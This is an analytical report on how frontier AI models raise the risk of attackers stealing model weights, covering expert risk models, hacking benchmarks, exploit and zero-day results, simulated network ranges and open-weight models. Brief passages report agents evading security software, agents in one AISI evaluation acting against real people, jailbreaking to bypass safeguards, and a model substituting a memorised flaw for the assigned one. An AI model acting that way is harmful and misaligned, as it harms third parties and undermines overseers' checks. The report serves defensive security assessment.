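Frontier developers are much better defended than small companies, so the size and strength of the target matters a great deal for weight theft. Murray and colleagues looked for signs that AI lets attackers take on harder targets, and the results are mixed. With AI, more ransomware groups attack small companies, but hardly any more attack large ones. In the scenarios where OC4 attackers sabotage electricity networks, stronger AI draws more attackers towards large networks than towards small ones, but successful attacks on the large networks still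 increase less.

The large network is the model's closest match to a well-defended AI company, since the researchers put its protection between SL3 and SL4. But that scenario describes a state trying to cause a blackout, which doesn't require moving terabytes of data out of the building.

The attackers' goal in the espionage scenario is closer to weight theft, because they want to copy valuable files. In the model, late-2025 AI makes this attack less dangerous. Some of the simulated experts' reasons are plausible, such as that unreliable tools could hinder a skilled team. But Murray and colleagues also trace the drop to a flaw in the method. The estimates without AI included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The simulated experts often left these out, so the average fell even when they expected AI to make little difference. The result is therefore weak evidence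 that AI won't help states steal weights.

#### What the estimates can't show

A more basic limit is that the model can estimate how much worse existing attacks might become, but it isn't designed to show whether weaker attackers can now do something new. The researchers left out combinations of attackers and targets they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. Where nobody attempts an attack today, the model starts with zero attackers, and multiplying by any uplift still gives zero.

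The model's results also depend on the experts' guesses. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value, apparently without noticing it. The model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defences stay the same, and both assumptions probably make the danger look greater. SaferAI hasn't yet checked the model against real incidents. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models how AI might help attackers build destructive self-spreading software, notes that few such risk models exist, so there is little to compare SaferAI's with.

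One reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected that asking experts directly how much damage they expect would probably be more accurate than multiplying many separate guesses. That may be true of the total, but separate guesses let critics see which step produced a result. Without them, the problem in the espionage scenario would have been hard to find.

### Official forecasts

The NCSC forecasts described earlier date from January 2024 and May 2025. In the first, the NCSC expected AI to help less-skilled attackers mostly with social engineering and not with moving through a network. SaferAI's human experts similarly thought late-2025 AI would add little to criminals' chance of spreading between machines. The extortion campaign against 17 organisations is harder to reconcile with the 2024 forecast, because it was run by a criminal with limited technical skills and took more than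 persuasive emails. However, a single case doesn't show how common such attacks were.

In the second, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to use AI's full potential in the near term. A commercial model has since outperformed nearly every team in a university contest. That doesn't contradict the forecast about states, which is hard to check because states keep their operations secret and nobody has defined AI's full potential.

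Forecasters who rank attackers by skill may also need a different way to sort them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), writing for Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts to see how attackers use AI. They found patterns that cast doubt on judging an attacker's danger by technical sophistication or by the range of techniques used. However, account records can't measure uplift because they don't show what the same people would have managed without AI.

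## Tests of single skills: hacking exercises, bug bounties and unknown flaws

In most tests of AI's hacking ability, researchers give a model a target and a goal, let it work alone and repeat the test with each new model. These tests don't measure uplift, because nobody attempts the same task without AI. But if a model finishes a task after one instruction, the person who gave the instruction didn't need the skill to do the task themselves.

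### Hacking exercises

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks suit someone with less than a year of experience, while expert tasks typically require more than ten. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice tasks just over 10 per cent of the time in early 2024 and half the time by late 2025.

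No model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available.

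AISI ran each expert task five times and let the model use up to 50 million tokens per run. A score means little without the token budget, which limits how long the model can keep reading, reasoning and trying things. Retrying a task, like repeating an attack on a company, helps only if failure is partly bad luck, and the average score doesn't show whether it is.

AISI also compares models with people by estimating how long each task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time with only 2.5 million tokens. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

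How far they beat it is unclear, because AISI had too few difficult tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The human times are also rough, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

Other capture-the-flag tests have the same problem. VentureBeat reported that Mythos Preview solved all of Cybench, one of the two task sets in Murray and colleagues' risk model. In 2025, their estimates for an AI that solves every task in both sets described a hypothetical model, but Mythos Preview has now met that condition for one set. OpenAI stopped using its own capture-the-flag test because recent models solved nearly all of it, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September 2026.

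Exercises can still show where the newest models are weak. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 22 short tasks in three areas. Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. In evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51.

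### From a published patch to a working attack

To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that makes the flawed software do something it shouldn't allow. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate skills and concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits. Across about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

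*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, reports one of the largest jumps between models. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The target was a test version of Firefox without the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's machine.

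Exploit writing matters most in the period after a software maker publishes a patch. The patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and every company that hasn't installed it remains exposed. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. The model picked 40 that looked usable and, for each, tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded, without human help after the first prompt.

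They describe two of these exploits in detail. The first took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the second took under a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher has historically needed days to weeks for such work. Both exploits depend on a setting that is off on most well-secured machines. Both also require that the attacker can already run programs on the machine, so they help with a later step of a theft and not with getting in.

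A model may also reproduce a published solution. In a few cases, Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs of the flaws it was working on. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI found a clearer case of a model relying on memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In one task, however, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from its training data and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra took control of the software far more often than Sol on this test and used fewer tokens.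 Astra also found two zero-days, which it could not have recalled from its training data, and used them in an exploit.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 real flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and the model has to turn that input into a working exploit. But the test's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so a model that scored 60 per cent could be close to the maximum.

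### Finding flaws that nobody knows about

Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure to look for zero-days. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Mythos Preview to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then examined the files, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, guessed at a possible flaw, ran the program to check and wrote a report. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

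This turned up a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers network requests. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and several others.

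Neither flaw would help a thief much. Crashing a server doesn't copy its files, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. A 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, was far more serious. It let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that shares files in a certain way. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit for it after several hours of scanning, with no human involvement after the initial request. Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked the model to find flaws of this type overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

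#### False alarms

By April 2026 Anthropic had thousands of findings that the model rated high or critical in severity, and hired experts had reviewed 198 of them. Their ratings matched the model's in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. Agreement may be lower across all the findings, because Anthropic sent the most severe ones to the reviewers first. Fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws had been fully patched at that time, so outsiders could check very little.

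The false-alarm rate also depends on the type of flaw. A standard tool can confirm whether an error in how a program uses memory is real, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false alarm among these errors. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that someone can bypass.

A stricter test is whether the people responsible for the software accept a report, as in bug-bounty programmes, where a company pays outsiders for flaws that it confirms. These programmes also limit what a tester may do. Carlini and colleagues examined closed-source browsers and operating systems only offline, on their own copies, to stay within the rules. Mythos Preview reconstructed likely source code from the finished program, then searched it for flaws. It found ways to take full control of smartphones and desktop computers, though Anthropic did not say how many.

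Software maintainers' assessments of flaws reported by AI vary widely. Firefox's developers confirmed all 112 flaws that Anthropic had found with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, but only one was real, and it was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, quoted by Epoch AI, saw no evidence that the new model found more than earlier tools had.

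In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security start-up AISLE reported that its own AI system had found six more zero-days in the corrected version of curl. This makes it less plausible that earlier AI tools had already found almost everything, which is one reading of the curl result. If the report is right, a well-audited program that a leading model has just searched can still contain flaws that a different system will find.

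It is still uncertain whether Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of recorded high and critical flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. This uncertainty matters less for weak attackers than for judging Mythos Preview, because if older and smaller models can also find flaws, more people have access to the skill.

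#### The newest models

OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system by finding new flaws. Security experts supervised the work but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself and had the source code, web access and standard research tools.

Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In the operating system, Astra took under 12 hours to find several new flaws and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

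OpenAI concluded from these and other tests that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, which requires a model to produce exploits for zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. Irregular's results are more modest. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges on real phones, databases and other products, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for Sol. It solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of the exploits that Irregular describes ran code inside a common browser with the sandbox turned off for the test. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would also need to escape the sandbox to take over the browser completely.

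The two sets of results may be consistent, because the targets differed and OpenAI's experts gave Astra a lot of time and computing power for each one. But a browser and an operating system are only two products, and Irregular's broader sample suggests that success against the best-protected systems remains rare.

### The HAWK case

Most software flaws are programming mistakes, but AI can now also find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures, a field with far fewer experts. It helped uncover one in HAWK, an experimental method for signing messages so that the recipient can verify who sent them. HAWK's designers, who include researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, built it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate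 for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview weakened HAWK. Several copies of the model read the published research, proposed ideas and tested them by computer. The successful idea was to exploit a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. One copy rejected this as unworkable, but another found a way to do it. Earlier research had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but had not shown whether anyone could.

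The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the security the designers intended.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The one researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

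That combination doesn't match any of RAND's attacker classes. One person working for a week fits OC2, but the cost is ten times the OC2 budget and a tenth of the OC3 budget. The result went beyond what public experts had found in two years, and RAND includes expertise ahead of public knowledge only in its definition of OC5. In this narrow field, spending on AI replaced experts whom an OC3 group would have had great difficulty hiring.

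Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary on a cryptography blog, calls this result and the HAWK attack "very different in quality". The AES attack works on 7 of the method's 10 rounds and requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody could carry it out. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, whereas they could check the HAWK attack by running it. Thieves have an advantage here because they only need attacks that run, which they can check the same way.

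The HAWK attack would not have helped anyone steal model weights, since nobody was using HAWK. A similar weakness in a signature method that companies use could be much more useful to attackers, for example by letting them pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

### What an attacker's budget would buy

The table lists published costs, which can be compared with RAND's budgets of $1,000 for OC1, $10,000 for OC2 and $1 million for OC3. The first four rows come from Carlini and colleagues, and the last comes from Anthropic's account of HAWK.

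| Work by Mythos Preview | Cost of using the model | Human help | Lowest class that could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a known Linux flaw, first example | Under $1,000 | Initial prompt | OC1, with most or all of its budget |
| Exploit for a known Linux flaw, second example | Under $2,000 | Initial prompt | OC2 |
| Search for unknown flaws in FFmpeg | About $10,000 | Initial prompt | OC2, with its whole budget |
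| Search for unknown flaws in OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Initial prompt | OC3 |
| Attack on HAWK | About $100,000 | One researcher for about a week | OC3 |

The two Linux exploits also fit RAND's time limits, which give even an amateur several days. But the table applies only if the attacker can get such a model and make it cooperate, and it leaves out equipment and the attacker's own time. The Linux examples are also successes that Anthropic chose to describe, and attackers would have to pay for failed attempts too.

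The low cost of the OpenBSD search, $20,000 for dozens of findings, can't be compared directly with the market prices RAND reported for a single zero-day. Buyers pay those prices for flaws they can use, and most of the OpenBSD findings were less serious than a flaw that only crashes the machine.

Costs are falling. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. If work like the HAWK attack became cheaper at that rate, its cost would fall from $100,000 to under $4,000 in three model generations, which an OC2 attacker could afford. It is unknown whether research problems follow the same trend as Irregular's tasks.

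### Why a flaw may not lead to the weights

Researchers choose the target in these tests, but a thief has to find a flaw in the particular systems that protect the weights. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives three reasons why a real flaw may be useless against a given victim: the victim may not run the flawed code, the attacker may have no way to send it any input, or the flaw may not combine with others into a complete attack.

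The FreeBSD exploit, for example, gives an outsider complete control of a server, but only if the server runs FreeBSD and shares files in a particular way. It is useless against a developer that keeps its weights on Linux machines. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them because of Linux's other defences. All its successful Linux attacks started from an account on the machine. It also found a flaw in software that separates customers who share a cloud computer, a barrier that could matter for weight theft, but it couldn't turn the flaw into a working attack.

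#### Unfamiliar systems

A thief also starts with less information than the model in a typical test. Anthropic and OpenAI usually gave the model the target's source code and a working copy. An outsider doesn't know which machines hold the weights, how they connect to each other or which programs and versions they run.

Missing source code is becoming less of an obstacle. In SRE-Bench, models have to work out what a program does from its compiled file alone. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of these challenges in at least one of four tries, compared with 68.7 per cent for Sol. But this kind of analysis requires a copy of the program. If a developer wrote the software itself and runs it only on its own servers, outsiders can send it requests but don't have a copy to analyse.

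One of OpenAI's tests, Sandbox Bench, comes closer to the systems inside an AI company. Its 22 targets are modelled on kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws in them are zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets and Sol broke one. Three of the targets were egress proxies, programs that control what data may leave a network, which would matter to a thief trying to move terabytes of weights. Astra got past one of the three. OpenAI notes that its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because further barriers surround it. The test supplied the source code, which a real outsider might not have.

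#### Stealth and reliability

Most of these tests don't penalise a model for being noticed. A model can crash a program hundreds of times while it looks for a flaw, but crashes on a company's servers may alert the security team. Evasion is also the skill in which Astra barely improved on Sol. If a theft had three steps at which the attacker must avoid detection, with a 52 per cent chance at each, the attacker would get through all three unnoticed only about 14 per cent of the time (0.52³). Irregular's score is an average over test tasks, not a measurement of any company's defences, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly the chance of staying unnoticed falls over several steps.

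Carlini and colleagues warn that their Linux exploits would probably stop working if someone built the same system with different settings. Tests often hide this kind of unreliability by allowing several attempts. ExploitBench, for instance, gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the software. A model with a 20 per cent chance on each independent attempt would get full marks 67 per cent of the time, but a thief using it would have only a 20 per cent chance if the first failure would raise an alarm.

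Attackers can improve those odds by practising on a copy of the victim's system. AI can do much of this work, as Astra did when it adapted its browser attack to the official release in 12 hours. Anyone can download a browser, but to practise on a copy of the machines that hold a developer's weights, a thief would first have to learn how the developer has set them up.

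## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks

A model that can find flaws and write exploits may still fail to combine these skills into a complete attack. Researchers test this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must get from a starting point to a distant goal. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from the 14 it estimated in its first paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026).

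### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

That paper reports that with a limit of 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 of the attack's 32 steps.

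A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in 3 of 10 according to a later post by AISI. Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their scores would differ by at least as much as they did here (3 and 6) more than a third of the time.

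Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and success at one doesn't affect the next. A model that gets past each step 90 per cent of the time finishes the attack only about 3 per cent of the time (0.9³²). It needs a success rate of about 96 per cent per step to finish 30 per cent of the time, and about 98 per cent to finish 60 per cent of the time. This helps explain how models went from never completing the attack to completing it regularly within a few months.

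AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed, getting stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial equipment. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. Stealing weights doesn't require controlling machinery, but the result shows that a developer can considerably improve a model's hacking ability without releasing a new model.

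The first results led AISI to conclude only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and setting off alarms doesn't count against a model. AISI also planted the weaknesses that lead to the goal.

### A hardened network

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and administers its corporate, management and research systems separately. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software that can block suspicious activity automatically. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody deliberately built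 in a route to the goal.

The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no account on the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines by obtaining the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave them only this goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

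Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78 per cent. A model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only 5 per cent of the time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

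Several features of the test helped the models. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

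Because of the router mistake, the models didn't have to defeat the whole design. But the mistake also shows that an expert team can spend months securing a small network, have a government agency review the design, and still leave a gap that AI finds. AISI also spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's staff ran that search, so it doesn't show that an outsider could have found the mistake.

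In 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would not help less-skilled attackers move through networks. It responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that AI's progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

### Networks with defenders or traps

Tests from the first half of 2026 give some idea of what active defence adds, though they predate Astra. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders, which could change settings, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. The attacker's success rate ranged from 41 to 100 per cent across the scenarios without defenders, and from 0 to 55 per cent with them.

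On two networks, one with 6 machines and the other with 30, the best defensive strategy cut the attacker's success from 100 per cent to zero. However, these sessions lasted only an hour, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours on Zero Energy, so the defence may not hold against a longer attack. In a longer exercise modelled on a military intelligence network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when there was one. On a simulated company network, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

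A smaller defending model spotted the attacker on that company network ten times faster than the larger one, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker still took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two longer exercises, so both firms have a commercial interest in the results.

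*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks had security software or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent, completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the networks. The agents sometimes altered their code to get past the security software, but they also walked into honeypots, left warning signs and failed to complete long sequences of steps.

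AI attackers also struggled against human defenders. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a contest in which experienced hackers directed AI agents against networks defended by student teams. According to the article, the agents could not yet match seasoned professionals or the country's most promising computer science students. The article appeared in May, about six months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so it provides little evidence about the strongest attackers now available.

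These results fit the modest scores that Irregular reported for Astra on avoiding detection. No one has shown models improving nearly as fast at getting through watched networks as they have at getting through unwatched ones. AISI hasn't published a run of Astra against security staff, so outsiders can't tell how much its success on Zero Energy depends on the absence of such staff.

### What money can buy

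An attacker can get further on The Last Ones by spending more on tokens. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million took Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 16. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* points out that the operator needs no technical sophistication for this and only has to allow a longer run and pay for it. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI likewise reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

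At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, RAND's budget of $1,000 for an OC1 attacker would pay for almost six runs, and the OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for almost 60. Runs by both Astra models also fit within an amateur's time limit of several days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, and the median cost of a successful run fell by about 60 per cent between them.

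Attackers can also spend money on repeated attempts. The network is the same in every run of The Last Ones, so when a model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10, its failures come from bad luck rather than a lack of weaknesses in the target. If runs are independent, three attempts at 30 per cent each give a 66 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten give 97 per cent. This is the more dangerous of the two situations described earlier, the one in which an attacker gains by trying again. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defender and spoil the later ones.

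But a larger budget can't make up for a weak model. A chart of AISI's results published by The Decoder shows that GPT-4o stops making progress early, while newer models continue well past a million tokens. Sol's successor succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy, where Sol had always failed. An attacker who can't get the best model may therefore gain little from spending more on an older one.

Knowledge of the target still helped in the AgentCyberRange tests. When Liu and colleagues told the agents which web pages were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each had, the best system's success on web applications rose from 16.1 to 33.0 per cent. A description of the network's layout and hints about its flaws raised that system's success inside the networks from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. An experienced operator could work out some of this information, and an insider could supply it.

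The low score on web applications is less reassuring for defenders than it looks, because an attacker may need only one flaw. The test contains 110 flaws in 15 applications, so a score of 16.1 per cent means finding a little over one per application on average, although not every flaw provides a way in.

These results suggest that money can now replace most of the expertise needed to take over a network that nobody is actively defending, if the attacker has a model as capable as Astra and can avoid its safeguards. AISI did not measure how much more a human attacker could do with the models than without them. It notes that human guidance, better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the agent's results.

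### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI uses its single-skill tasks to measure the long-term trend, because cyber ranges are too few and too recent to show one. It fits an exponential curve to the length of task that the most capable models at each date complete 80 per cent of the time.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. At the newer rate, tasks become 5.9 times as long after a year (2^(12/4.7)), compared with 2.8 times at the older rate. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from the research organisation METR's data on software tasks. An earlier independent analysis, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking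 tasks and found a doubling time of about 5 months.

Even a good estimate of this trend would not have reliably predicted when models could complete a whole attack. By AISI's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle 16-minute tasks. The Last Ones takes 20 hours, which is about 6.2 doublings longer. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would have reached that length after 29 months, in early 2028, but Mythos Preview finished the attack in April 2026.

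The main reason is that the two tests were run under different conditions. AISI's trend is based on 80 per cent reliability with 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens and succeeded in 30 per cent of its runs. AISI keeps the low token limit so that it can compare models over time. But a real attacker can pay for more tokens and accept a lower success rate, and so can attempt a 20-hour attack long before the trend line reaches 20 hours.

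Forecasts become even less reliable when models solve nearly every task in a test. AISI needs failures to estimate the task length at which a model's success begins to drop. Mythos Preview never failed the longest tasks, so its limit lies beyond them, but AISI can't tell how far. Any precise figure depends mostly on the shape of the curve that AISI chose. Without a token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length at all.

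Zero Energy has the same problem after a single round of tests. Sol always failed and both Astra models always succeeded, so the results can't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop Astra. Harder ranges take months to build, and safety problems can delay testing. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of them. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. Published results may therefore trail the best models by months.

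### From the ranges to a developer's weight servers

The servers that hold a frontier developer's weights differ from these ranges in ways that mostly make theft harder, though not always.

| | AISI's ranges | A developer's weight servers | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A machine with access to the network | The internet, unless the thief has a stolen account or an insider's help | Harder |
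| Layout | Small and self-contained | Many more machines, cloud services and software written in-house | Harder to map, but with more room for mistakes |
| Monitoring | Automated software at most | Security staff who can investigate and cut off access | Harder |
| After a failed attempt | The model starts again | The defender may be on alert | Harder |
| Goal | Control of the network or one password | Terabytes of data outside the building | Harder |
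| People | None | Employees and suppliers whom a thief can deceive or bribe | Easier |

The ranges also don't match RAND's security levels exactly. Zero Energy has some measures that RAND expects at SL1 and SL2, such as commercial security software and an outside review. It wasn't built to protect weights, so it has nothing like the SL3 interfaces that make weights hard to copy. Still, a model compromised a network with many recommended protections at a cost well within the OC1 budget. A developer that relies on such measures, without people watching the network, has reason to doubt that they would still stop an OC2 attacker.

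The goal may be the most important difference. The scrambled password that the models recovered from Zero Energy takes up 16 bytes, and one terabyte of weights is more than 60 billion times larger. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, reports that a leading model carried out a full attack on a real network without help, but the attack sequence it describes typically ends with control of the network, not the removal of large files.

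Defenders also have more time to stop the transfer of the weights than to stop the break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day, so a security team that reviews alerts once a day could miss the whole break-in. Brown and colleagues estimate that moving even compressed weights would take days. If so, the same team would have several chances to notice and stop the transfer, unless the thief had also taken control of the systems that monitor outgoing data.

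## Open-weight and jailbroken models as a source of attack ability

When GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network, AISI had disabled the model's safeguards. OpenAI doesn't offer that version to the public, so an attacker who wants similar help has to use either an open-weight model or a closed model, by getting round its safeguards or using someone else's access. Open-weight models are less capable, but nobody can stop an attacker from using them.

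### How far open models trail

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek respectively, on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

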